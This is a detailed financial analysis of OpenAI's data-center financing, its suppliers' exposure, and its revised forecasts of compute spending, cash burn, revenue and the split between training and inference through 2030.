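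Nvidia has announced a guarantee of part of OpenAI's obligations in Ohio. In August, Augment's *OpenAI* described reports that Nvidia was negotiating a larger amount, up to $250 billion, to support construction and a lease, excluding chips. Nvidia declined to comment. The talks may have concerned the same Ohio campus, so adding the $250 billion to the announced guarantee could count the same support twice.

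Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the new forms of financing obscure contingent obligations, which are payments a company owes only if something goes wrong. Nvidia, for example, would have to pay OpenAI's Ohio rent only if OpenAI defaulted, and a default would probably come when demand for Nvidia's chips was also weak.

### Does the arrangement protect OpenAI?

OpenAI could not have financed this much capacity by itself. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, the $122 billion round OpenAI closed in March (OpenAI, 2026) would pay for only about three gigawatts, a tenth of the amount Altman had described. Renting gives OpenAI far more capacity without large loans, and its suppliers bear the initial cost of construction delays. They also own much of the equipment, so they lose money if it becomes obsolete sooner than expected.

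OpenAI also has some bargaining power. A supplier that gets half its backlog from OpenAI may accept lower or later payments rather than push its largest customer into bankruptcy. OpenAI has already given up planned capacity in Texas and Norway, where Microsoft leased space instead. But it may not have signed final contracts for that capacity, so these cases are weak evidence of what leaving the Oracle or Azure contracts would cost.

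OpenAI is less protected if the data centers open on time but its revenue falls short, because it would then owe large, probably fixed payments for capacity it could not use profitably. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* cites a source who told The Information that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had privately expressed concern about the company's exposure to its computing costs.

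### Which suppliers are most exposed

If OpenAI could not pay, much of the loss would fall on its suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold most of the contracts. *The OpenAI Bubble*, from Where's Your Ed At, attributes $748 billion of their combined backlog to OpenAI, as well as at least $70 billion of the backlog at smaller suppliers, including CoreWeave and Cerebras. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it could lose much of that investment as well as a customer.

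Bernstein nevertheless considers the large cloud companies' near-term contract risk limited. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that Moerdler is more concerned about companies that specialize in renting out computing capacity. They depend on expensive financing and continued demand, so they would be more exposed if the capacity shortage eased. For now, a supplier that loses a customer can probably find another. 鲍 and 张 report that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said chip supply meets only about 70% of demand. If supply became plentiful, a new customer would probably pay less, but the supplier's debts would stay the same.

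CoreWeave is the clearest example, with free cash flow of negative $5.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It rents many of its data centers. In late 2025 it had $14 billion of debt and another $39.1 billion of future data-center leases, according to Fortune, but its OpenAI contracts have maximum values and do not guarantee that much revenue. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15% in October 2026, Parekh reports. At that rate, replacing $14 billion of debt would cost $2.1 billion a year in interest.

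New developers may be even more dependent on one customer. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared AI companies' largest commitments with the suppliers' annual revenue. The commitment was 9.9 times annual revenue for Oracle and 2,057 times for SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio campus. SB Energy's ratio is high partly because the company has little revenue yet, but it also has little other income to fall back on.

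Investors already seem to treat bad news about OpenAI as bad news for its suppliers. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to CNBC figures cited by Cape Fear Advisors. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls. The $70 billion figure was based on a different way of counting sales through cloud partners, so the gap did not mean that OpenAI had lost $20 billion of business.

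Oracle does not clearly belong to either of Bernstein's two groups. It has a large software business, which CoreWeave lacks, but unlike Microsoft it spends far more on construction than its operations generate. Nearly half its backlog comes from OpenAI, so a missed payment could hurt Oracle much more than it would hurt Microsoft or Amazon.

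## OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025 to 2026

While its suppliers borrowed to build data centers, OpenAI kept raising its forecast of what it would pay for computing through 2030. The total was $450 billion in September 2025. By July 2026 it was $750 billion or $856 billion, depending on the report. OpenAI did not publish these forecasts. Journalists got them from company documents and unnamed sources, and described them in slightly different words.

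| Date reported | Total | Period | What it covers | First reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $350 billion | 2025–2030 | Renting servers from cloud companies | The Information |
| September 2025 | $450 billion | 2025–2030 | The same, plus backup servers | The Information |
| 20 February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 | Total compute spend | CNBC |
| February 2026 | $665 billion | Through 2030 | Running and training AI | The Information |
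| 22 July 2026 | About $750 billion | Through 2030 | Computing power | The Wall Street Journal |
| 18 September 2026, from a July presentation | About $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | The Financial Times |

### Server rental in the 2025 forecasts

In September 2025, OpenAI executives told shareholders that the company would spend about $100 billion over five years renting backup servers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers* (2025). OpenAI already expected to spend $350 billion on server rentals from 2025 through 2030. The Information, which first reported the plan, put the combined total at $450 billion.

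OpenAI wanted the backup servers for sudden spikes in use and for training future models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company often had to delay products or hold back features because it lacked computing capacity. With the backup servers, server rentals would average about $85 billion a year for five years, or $425 billion. That leaves roughly $25 billion for 2025, which is plausible because Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $17.2 billion that year.

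That month, *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) also reported a much lower OpenAI forecast of more than $150 billion in computing costs from 2025 through 2030. Wong separately mentioned the rising cost of developing models, so the $150 billion probably covers only the cost of running them for users.

OpenAI made the September forecasts before it signed its $250 billion contract with Microsoft and its first large contract with Amazon. The February target of $600 billion was a third higher than the $450 billion total.

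### Two totals in February 2026

The same month CNBC and Reuters reported the $600 billion target, The Information reported that OpenAI would spend $665 billion through 2030 on running and training its AI. About two-thirds of that would go to training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

The $65 billion gap is too large to be a rounding difference, and different starting years can't fully explain it either. Even if only the larger total included 2025, that would account for at most $34 billion, OpenAI's total costs that year.

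The two totals may cover different things, since "running and training" AI could include costs such as buying data or paying researchers, which "compute spend" would normally leave out. They could also come from different documents. The $665 billion figure is more detailed because The Information saw financial forecasts with annual amounts, while the $600 billion figure was a round target from unnamed sources. Later forecasts are therefore worth comparing with both.

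### The rise to $750 billion

On 22 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised its spending forecast to about $750 billion. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026), the newspaper relied on one person with knowledge of the projections and attributed the increase to new agreements with cloud companies.

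Several known deals could account for much of the extra $150 billion:

- Amazon's $100 billion expansion adds about $60 billion by the end of 2030, if the February target did not already include it.
- OpenAI's contract with Cerebras grew from more than $10 billion to more than $20 billion.
- OpenAI's Oracle contracts now total 6 gigawatts, 鲍 and 张 report, which is 1.5 gigawatts more than the $300 billion agreement covers. At Oracle's average rent, the difference would cost $20 billion a year. Some of it may be older capacity at the Abilene campus, however.

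On the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI also announced the first data center for which it would be lead developer and designer, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). This is the 3.2-gigawatt project in Georgia. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI raises its projected compute spending to $750B through 2030* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed $20 billion to the site. The project's cost has been reported elsewhere as $30 billion or more. Georgia Power will supply the electricity in stages between 2028 and 2032.

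### Why the July figures differ by $106 billion

According to Stan, the Financial Times reported the $856 billion figure in September from a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. The two totals therefore date from about the same time but differ by $106 billion.

The figures most likely differ because they cover different things. The Journal's figure was for "computing power", which its headline called "cloud spending", while the presentation's covered computing power and infrastructure. If the lower figure is mostly rent, it may leave out buildings and chips that OpenAI pays for directly.

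The Georgia project shows how large those costs could be. At Nvidia's estimate of $37.5 billion per gigawatt, chips and related equipment for 3.2 gigawatts would cost $120 billion. If OpenAI installed three-fifths of this equipment by the end of 2030, it would spend $72 billion on equipment and $20 billion on the site, or $92 billion in total. That would account for most of the gap, although OpenAI could rent the chips instead.

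However, the $750 billion total may already include some construction. 东方财富网's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026) attributes the increase from $600 billion partly to OpenAI's efforts to build its own data centers. Quartz (2026) described the $750 billion as spending on "computing infrastructure", which is close to the wording for the higher figure.

The presentation may also have included deals that OpenAI had not yet signed. In July OpenAI was negotiating with Nvidia over financial support for the Ohio campus, according to *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风”* (黄, 2026). If OpenAI prepared the presentation for those talks, it would have had good reason to include the campus, even though it did not sign the lease until August. A forecast based on existing cloud agreements would have left the campus out.

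It is less likely that OpenAI replaced the $750 billion figure with $856 billion later in July. The New York Times was still reporting $750 billion on 9 September, according to 鲍 and 张, though it may have been repeating the earlier figure. A different starting year wouldn't explain the difference, because the $856 billion total begins in 2026. If the $750 billion total began in 2025, it would cover an extra year, and the gap over the same years would be wider.

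### How much of the 43% rise is real

OpenAI's spending forecast rose by $256 billion, or 43%, from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. Stan cautions that part of the increase could be due to a change in definition, since the February figure covered compute and the July figure also covered infrastructure.

If the $106 billion gap between the July figures is entirely a difference in scope, OpenAI's forecast, as defined in February, rose by $150 billion, or 25%, from $600 billion to $750 billion. If The Information's $665 billion is the better comparison for the July presentation, the forecast rose by $191 billion, or 29%. Either way, OpenAI raised its forecast by at least 25% in five months, unless the $750 billion also covers more than the February target did.

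### Annual cash burn

OpenAI also gave investors forecasts of its cash burn. The Decoder lists three versions by year, all from The Information. In the table below, a minus sign means OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it took in. The last row gives the total for 2026 through 2030.

| Year | Early 2025 forecast | Autumn 2025 forecast | February 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −$2 billion | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
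| 2025 | −$7 billion | −$9 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026 | −$8 billion | −$17 billion | −$25 billion |
| 2027 | −$20 billion | −$35 billion | −$57 billion |
| 2028 | −$11 billion | −$47 billion | −$85 billion |
| 2029 | +$12 billion | −$8 billion | −$51 billion |
| 2030 | +$41 billion | +$38 billion | +$39 billion |
| Total, 2026–2030 | +$14 billion | −$69 billion | −$179 billion |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to take in slightly more cash than it spent over those five years. A year later it expected to burn $179 billion. The widely quoted figure of $115 billion, which covers 2025 through 2029, comes from the autumn forecast. Muppidi suggested in *The $115 Billion Reason OpenAI Will Raise More Money* that needs on this scale could lead OpenAI to look beyond venture capital and borrow for individual projects.

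The five-year totals understate how much OpenAI has to raise, because only the last year has positive cash flow. In the February forecast, OpenAI would burn $218 billion from 2026 through 2029 before generating $39 billion in cash in 2030.

Between autumn and February, OpenAI raised its 2030 revenue forecast from $200 billion to more than $280 billion, but its forecast of the money left after payments barely changed. Its expected payments in 2030 must therefore have risen by about as much as revenue, from $162 billion to at least $241 billion.

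The autumn forecast also relied on costs leveling off. Subtracting each year's forecast cash flow from its forecast revenue gives payments of $147 billion in 2028, $153 billion in 2029 and $162 billion in 2030. Payments would grow by only 10% over two years while revenue doubled. That looks harder to achieve now, because Bernstein expects OpenAI's payments under its computing deals to keep rising until 2031.

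By May 2026, OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of about $305 billion from 2026 through 2030. The July presentation lowered the forecast to $278 billion. Both figures come from the Financial Times. Reuters could not immediately verify the July figure (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*).

The increase from $179 billion in February to $305 billion in May is the largest revision in the series. The Amazon expansion could explain up to $60 billion of it. Some of the rest may come from a change of measure. Free cash flow always subtracts capital expenditure, but "cash burn" has no standard definition, so a company could, for example, leave out some equipment purchases or count money it receives from a partner.

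The choice of measure made little difference while OpenAI bought almost no assets, but it would matter much more if OpenAI paid for its own buildings in Georgia or bought chips to use in Ohio.

The summer 2025 investor documents also forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028, according to Smith. That is well above the $47 billion of cash burn in the autumn forecast for the same year.

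### Revenue forecasts

OpenAI raised its revenue forecasts along with its spending forecasts. The autumn 2025 figures come from The Decoder, and the July 2026 figures come from 新浪网's *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (2026). The February total is an estimate based on The Information's report that OpenAI expected about 27% more revenue than before.

| Year | Autumn 2025 forecast | February 2026 forecast | July 2026 forecast |
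|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | $30 billion | $36 billion |
| 2027 | $60 billion | About $62 billion | Not reported |
| 2028 | About $100 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2029 | $145 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2030 | About $200 billion | More than $280 billion | $350 billion |
| Total, 2026–2030 | $535 billion | About $680 billion | About $840 billion |

In February OpenAI added almost nothing to its revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027, so nearly all the extra revenue it expected was at least two years away. The higher computing costs would start sooner, and OpenAI raised its expected cash burn for those two years by $30 billion.

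According to The Decoder, OpenAI's February forecast for 2030 expected revenue of about $150 billion from consumers, $70 billion from ChatGPT Enterprise and other business products, $47.5 billion from software developers who pay to use its models, and $15 billion from hardware and other new products. OpenAI was aiming for 2.75 billion weekly users, three times the 910 million it had in February. The consumer forecast works out at about $55 a year per user, including those who pay nothing.

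Revenue would have to grow about 77% a year to go from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. At that steady rate, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. OpenAI's total is $80 billion higher, so the company must expect faster growth at first and slower growth later.

新浪网 reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by about 20% in July 2026, after the company released new models. In *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话*, 赵 reports that Friar told staff that July had added more annualized revenue than the whole second quarter, and estimates from this that the total was close to $60 billion by the end of July. That estimate was probably too high, since the Financial Times reported in October that annualized revenue was only approaching $50 billion.

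### Spending can rise while burn falls

Cash burn falls when the cash coming in rises by more than the cash going out. If OpenAI spends an extra $30 billion on compute and receives an extra $40 billion from customers, its burn falls by $10 billion. Burn can also fall if OpenAI pays suppliers later, cuts other costs or gets a partner to pay for something OpenAI had planned to buy.

Stan attributes the combination of higher spending and lower burn to partners, who finance much of the construction. 新浪网 partly attributes the lower burn to better sales. But the usual comparison sets a rise in OpenAI's compute forecast between February and July against a fall in its burn forecast between May and July. Both forecasts rose from February to July.

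| 2026–2030 | February forecast | July forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $680 billion | About $840 billion | +$160 billion |
| Computing costs | $665 billion | $856 billion | +$191 billion |
| Cash burn or negative free cash flow | $179 billion | $278 billion | +$99 billion |
| Implied other costs | About $194 billion | About $262 billion | +$68 billion |

The last row is the amount OpenAI must spend on salaries, marketing, Microsoft's share of its revenue and everything else for the other three numbers to be consistent. This calculation assumes that the $665 billion starts in 2026 and that OpenAI pays all the computing costs in cash by the end of 2030.

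These other costs equal 29% of revenue in the February forecast and 31% in the July forecast. The similarity suggests that OpenAI expects to pay most of the $856 billion itself. If partners were covering $100 billion of it, OpenAI's other costs would have to be $362 billion, or 43% of revenue, to produce the same cash burn. Partners pay for much of the construction, but OpenAI probably already accounts for this in its forecasts by counting rent instead of building costs.

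None of the reports gives a compute forecast for May, so the $27 billion improvement between May and July is harder to explain. Better sales could easily account for it, because it equals only about 3% of the revenue OpenAI expected over the five years.

### Funding and the remaining gap

The Decoder reports that OpenAI ended 2025 with about $40 billion in cash. The $122 billion funding round that closed in March 2026 would bring this to $162 billion. Under the February forecast, OpenAI would burn $82 billion of it in 2026 and 2027 and run out near the end of 2028. Without the $35 billion that Amazon will invest only if OpenAI meets certain conditions, the money would last until about mid-2028. 新浪网 also reports that OpenAI could use up the March funding as early as 2028.

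Under the July forecast of $278 billion, OpenAI would need to raise at least $116 billion by the end of 2030. If it still expects to take in $39 billion in 2030, it would need to raise $155 billion by the end of 2029, and more to keep cash in reserve.

In September OpenAI was negotiating another funding round. According to 新浪网, investors had discussed a valuation of $1.2 trillion and OpenAI was pushing for more. A higher valuation lets OpenAI sell less of the company to raise the same amount. Raising $116 billion would mean selling just under 10% at $1.2 trillion, but about 14% at March's valuation of $852 billion.

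A stock market listing could also raise the money, but OpenAI postponed its plans for one in the fall. Its official reason was public concern about the risks of AI. Some investors said people inside OpenAI also doubted whether the market would fairly value a company that was still losing money.

In November 2025, the bank HSBC forecast that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030 and would have to cover the gap with debt, new shares or faster revenue growth, Fortune reports. HSBC assumed infrastructure costs of $792 billion from late 2025 through 2030. That was far above the $450 billion OpenAI had given shareholders two months earlier, but it falls between OpenAI's two totals from July 2026.

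HSBC's estimate predates the $122 billion round. Subtracting the whole round would reduce the gap to $85 billion, somewhat less than the $116 billion implied by OpenAI's July forecast. But HSBC may already have counted some of the round, such as Nvidia's planned investment.

Both gaps are small compared with the revenue OpenAI needs. If revenue from 2026 through 2030 was 10% below the July forecast and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would have to raise another $84 billion. 新浪网 reports that OpenAI has already cut prices sharply for business customers to compete with Anthropic and with cheaper models that anyone can download.

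## How the spending was divided between training and inference

Reuters gave no breakdown of the $600 billion, but the forecasts behind The Information's $665 billion total divide the spending between training and inference. Reuters also cited The Information's finding that a fourfold rise in inference costs had reduced OpenAI's adjusted gross margin from 40% to 33% in 2025.

### Why the margin fell in 2025

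OpenAI's 33% margin on 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion implies that the direct cost of serving customers was about $8.8 billion, or 67% of revenue. In 2024, a 40% margin on $3.7 billion implies a cost of $2.2 billion, or 60% of revenue. Costs therefore rose fourfold, as The Information reported, while revenue rose about 3.5-fold.

The Decoder reports that demand for ChatGPT and the API, the service through which software developers pay to use OpenAI's models, was higher than OpenAI had planned for. OpenAI had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices. A customer that needs chips immediately has to choose from what is available and has little power to bargain, whereas an order placed years ahead gives the supplier time to build and a long contract over which to recover the cost.

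Price was probably only part of the problem. OpenAI had aimed for a 46% margin on forecast revenue of about $13.0 billion, which would have meant direct costs of $7.0 billion. Actual costs were $1.8 billion (25%) higher, but revenue beat the forecast by less than 1%. If demand was much higher than expected, most of the extra use brought in no extra money. It may have come from free ChatGPT users, or from subscribers who used it more for the same monthly fee.

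Reuters gives a lower revenue projection of $10 billion, perhaps from an earlier plan. If the 46% target belonged to that plan, OpenAI expected direct costs of $5.4 billion and exceeded that by 63%, while revenue exceeded its projection by 31%.

### The forecast through 2030

According to The Decoder, training accounts for nearly $440 billion (66%) of the $665 billion. That leaves about $225 billion (34%) for inference.

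OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. That leaves about $343 billion of the $440 billion training budget for 2028 through 2030, an average of $114 billion a year. More than three-quarters of the budget therefore falls in the last three years of the forecast, which are the hardest to predict.

Forecasts that the Wall Street Journal saw in spring 2026 support this calculation. *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, an April article carried by Yahoo Finance, says OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing power for AI research in 2028 and slightly more in 2029. It says spending would then fall below "$100 million" in 2030, which must be a slip for $100 billion. Spending of $121 billion, $123 billion and $99 billion, for example, would fit these forecasts and total exactly $343 billion.

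In September 2025, OpenAI expected to spend $19 billion on training in 2026 and more than $150 billion on inference by 2030, according to The Decoder. By February it had raised the 2026 training forecast by 68% and the long-term inference forecast by up to 50%. It raised its revenue forecast by only 27%, so it now expected to spend more on both training and inference per dollar of revenue.

Applying training's 66% share to the $600 billion target would give about $397 billion for training and $203 billion for inference. This is an estimate based on a different forecast, not a figure that OpenAI or its investors reported. The split depends on why the other forecast is $65 billion higher. If the difference is all training, the $600 billion consists of $375 billion for training and $225 billion for inference, or 63% training. If it is all inference, the split is $440 billion to $160 billion,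 or 73% training. Training accounts for most of the spending in either case, provided that the two forecasts otherwise cover the same things.

The ratio is less useful for the July 2026 total of $856 billion, because that total includes infrastructure, and a new data center can be used for either training or inference.

### What "training" includes

A released model comes from a final training run, which can take months on tens of thousands of chips. Before starting one, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial data for the model to learn from, and sometimes train whole models that the company never releases. All of this uses the same kinds of chips as the final run.

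Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Final runs made up 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese AI companies that published their compute spending when they went public. The estimates are rough, but in all three cases most of the money went to other work.

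If final training runs kept their 2024 share of 10% at OpenAI through 2030, they would account for only about $44 billion of the $440 billion. That share could easily change. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

OpenAI has not published a definition of the "training" line in its forecasts, and it has divided the spending differently in past documents. In figures it showed investors in September 2024, it listed $3 billion for training compute that year and a separate $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the combined total $5 billion, the figure Denain and Wu use. Epoch AI combined the two categories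 because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished them.

The 2026 forecasts probably combine them too. The Journal's figures are for "AI research" and The Information's are for training, but the two sets are almost entirely consistent for 2028 through 2030. If "training" meant only final runs or work on models that OpenAI released, the research figures should be much higher than the training ones. The $440 billion therefore most likely includes experiments, synthetic data and failed runs.

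The match also suggests that the $440 billion leaves out researchers' pay, because the Journal's figures cover only computing power. Epoch AI estimated that pay accounted for $4.6 billion of OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025, more than half as much as research compute.

### The 2025 accounts and the cost of free users

About half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went to serving free users. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent more than $8 billion on inference that year, including around $4.5 billion for paying users, which leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts total inference costs for the year at $8.4 billion.

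The adjusted gross margin of 33% implies direct costs of $8.8 billion, so it must include the cost of free users. If OpenAI counted only the $4.5 billion for paying users, the margin would be about 66%. Some reports do use margins for paying users only. Fortune (2025), for example, relayed a finding by The Information that OpenAI had better "compute margins" on paid accounts than Anthropic. Readers who compare such a margin with the 33% figure could wrongly conclude that OpenAI's business had suddenly improved or collapsed.

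OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron obtained, do not have separate lines for training and inference. They sort costs by business function:

| Cost | 2024 | 2025 | Charged by Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
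| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Total | $12.48 billion | $34 billion | $17.2 billion |

Research and development includes salaries, employee shares and data as well as training, and cost of revenue appears to leave out part of the inference bill. The two lines are therefore a poor measure of how spending was divided between training and inference, although TechSpot broadly treats them that way. They would give a split of 72% to 28%, and its similarity to the forecast of 66% to 34% is misleading.

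The accounts imply a gross margin of 43%, which is 10 points higher than OpenAI's "adjusted" margin, even though companies usually adjust margins to make them look better. The adjusted measure includes $1.3 billion more in direct costs than the audited cost of revenue, so OpenAI must record at least that much of the cost of serving users on another line of its accounts.

Epoch AI suggests that the other line is sales and marketing, reasoning that free access is OpenAI's main form of advertising. It noticed that The Information first reported only $300 million of sales and marketing costs for 2024, but that its later figure for the first half of 2025 implied a much higher 2024 total. The audited 2024 figure of $1.11 billion, published after Epoch AI's suggestion, fits the higher total. Sales and marketing costs then rose fivefold in 2025, faster than revenue.

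The Microsoft column is evidence against putting all $4 billion in sales and marketing, because Microsoft's charges in that category came to only $527 million. Other cloud companies would have had to charge the remaining $3.5 billion or so. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI spent around $17 billion on compute in the whole year, about as much as Microsoft alone charged.

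Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue complicates the calculation. At the reported rate of 20%, it would have been about $2.6 billion in 2025. Epoch AI leaves this payment out of its margin calculation but notes that standard accounting would include it in the cost of revenue. If OpenAI included it, only $4.9 billion of the reported cost of revenue would be left for everything else. That is just above the $4.5 billion cost of serving paying users, so almost all the cost of serving free users would have to be elsewhere in the accounts.

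Billing records from 2024 also suggest that OpenAI spreads inference over several expense lines. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* lists charges for inference on Microsoft's Azure cloud of $748 million, $1.005 billion and $1.467 billion in the last three quarters of that year. These total $3.22 billion, while the audited cost of revenue for the full year was only $2.65 billion. If the records are right, OpenAI booked at least $570 million of inference outside cost of revenue. That inference could have served free users or researchers' own experiments.

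The evidence indicates that OpenAI records some of the cost of free users outside the cost of revenue, probably in sales and marketing, but the amount could be from about $1 billion to $4 billion. The adjusted margin is a better guide to total inference costs than the audited cost of revenue.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, with a larger share for research in 2024. Epoch AI's earlier work put research compute at $8.3 billion in 2025, or 49% of the total if inference cost $8.8 billion. But the accounts show that Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $10.59 billion for research and development. If all of that was for compute, the research share was at least 55%.

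Computing credits from Microsoft may explain the difference. OpenAI would record the cost of any capacity it obtained with credits, but that cost would not appear in a tally of its cash payments.

Research therefore took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, well below the two-thirds it forecast through 2030. OpenAI was planning to shift back toward training in 2026, with forecasts of $32 billion for training and, according to Sacra, $14.1 billion for inference, a training share of 69%. The $46 billion total is close to the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend on compute that year.

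### Do the forecast margins fit $225 billion?

The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected its adjusted gross margin to recover to between 52% and 67% in the coming years. It had previously aimed for 70% by 2029. These margins provide a second way to estimate inference costs.

The February forecast implies revenue of about $680 billion from 2026 through 2030. Direct costs would be $326 billion at a constant margin of 52%, or $224 billion at a constant 67%, the highest margin in the forecast. The $225 billion for inference is almost exactly what OpenAI would spend if it had that highest margin every year.

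Inference costs of $14.1 billion on $30 billion of revenue give a margin of 53% for 2026. The table below assumes that the margin rises by 3.5 percentage points a year to 67% in 2030. The revenue figures for 2028 and 2029 are estimates that bring the total to $680 billion. The training figures for 2029 and 2030 are the ones that fit the Journal's description.

| Year | Revenue | Margin | Direct costs | Training | Training share |
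|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | 53% | $14 billion | $32 billion | 69% |
| 2027 | $62 billion | 56.5% | $27 billion | $65 billion | 71% |
| 2028 | $118 billion | 60% | $47 billion | $121 billion | 72% |
| 2029 | $190 billion | 63.5% | $69 billion | $123 billion | 64% |
| 2030 | $280 billion | 67% | $92 billion | $99 billion | 52% |
| Total | $680 billion | 63% on average | About $250 billion | $440 billion | 64% |

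Direct costs come to about $250 billion, $25 billion more than the forecasts leave for inference. If the margin recovered faster, reaching 67% in 2027 and staying there, direct costs would be about $229 billion, and rounding in the published figures could account for the remaining gap.

Direct costs may also include items other than computing, such as payment fees and customer support. In 2025 they were about $0.4 billion, or roughly 5%, higher than Sacra's figure for inference. The same proportion of $250 billion would be about $12 billion, or half the gap. The margins and the $225 billion are therefore roughly compatible, but only if OpenAI's margin improves quickly.

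The table also shows that training's share of the spending, which averages two-thirds, would drop from around 70% through 2028 to about half in 2030. OpenAI expected research spending to fall that year while revenue was still growing quickly, and its forecast of positive cash flow in 2030 relies on this change. Training would cost slightly more than the company's entire revenue in 2026 and 2027, but only about 35% of revenue by 2030.

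OpenAI could get much of the way from a 33% margin to 67% by earning money from free users, who already account for around half the cost of answering questions. In September 2025 it forecast average revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and $15 in 2030, from sources such as shopping commissions and possibly advertising.

By early 2026 ChatGPT had about 910 million weekly users, of whom around 50 million paid. Dividing the $4 billion for 2025 by the other 860 million gives a cost of just under $5 per free user. Revenue of $2 per free user would not cover that, but $15 would cover it three times over. At $15 each, free users would have added $12.9 billion to OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and the margin would have been 66% if inference costs had stayed the same.

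This example is generous to OpenAI because it leaves out the cost of selling and displaying ads and assumes that free users would not use more computing by 2030. They probably will, because newer models often reason at length before answering. But if OpenAI could earn as much from free users as it expects, it could have a high margin in 2030 without a dramatic fall in the cost of computing.

### Which costs OpenAI could cut

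If people use OpenAI's products less than expected, its revenue and inference costs both fall. OpenAI has already paid for training by then, and it does not get that money back if customers prefer a competitor's model.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI then earned around $2 billion in gross profit from all its products in the four months before GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5. The comparison is rough because some of the earlier research also helped later models.

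Suppose that use of OpenAI's products, and therefore its revenue, is 10% below the February forecast through 2030. Revenue falls by $68 billion and inference costs by about $22 billion, leaving a $46 billion gap that OpenAI could fill by cutting training spending by about 10%. If revenue instead falls by the same amount because OpenAI has to lower its prices, people still use its products as much as forecast, so inference costs don't fall and training spending would have to shrink by 15%.

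Training is easier to cut than inference in the sense that no customer immediately loses service when OpenAI cancels an experiment. But according to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and a company that stopped developing new models could lose its paying users within a year or two. OpenAI can reduce training for a while, but it probably can't stop without giving up the revenue growth in its forecasts.

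OpenAI also has some control over its inference spending. It can limit free use, direct simple questions to cheaper models or close a product, as it did with its video generator, Sora, in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that making Sora 2 videos cost roughly $250 million in 2025, about 3% of that year's inference bill, and brought in little revenue.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. During this training, a model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful answers more likely. Generating the attempts is the same operation as answering a customer, so much of the computing is technically inference. Denain and Wu call the method "inference-heavy" and assume it uses chips less efficiently than other training.

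Companies also run finished models to generate artificial data and to help with research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will eventually use about 20% of its compute to generate data, 35% for research experiments and 5% to 10% to run AI systems that do research. Training runs and outside customers would each get about 20%. A company could therefore use a large part of its compute to run models even though customers used only a fifth of it.

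For OpenAI's finances, the purpose of the computing matters more than the technical operation. Reinforcement learning therefore belongs with training, because it brings in no revenue when OpenAI pays for it and OpenAI can postpone it without turning away a customer. A supplier that bills by operation might classify it as inference, which is one reason Azure's charges may not match OpenAI's own categories.

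OpenAI can also move many chips between training and inference. Friar wrote that OpenAI has to commit to computing capacity years in advance, and that capacity sometimes exceeds demand and sometimes falls short. Researchers can use any spare chips, and if there are too few, OpenAI can take some from research or rent more.

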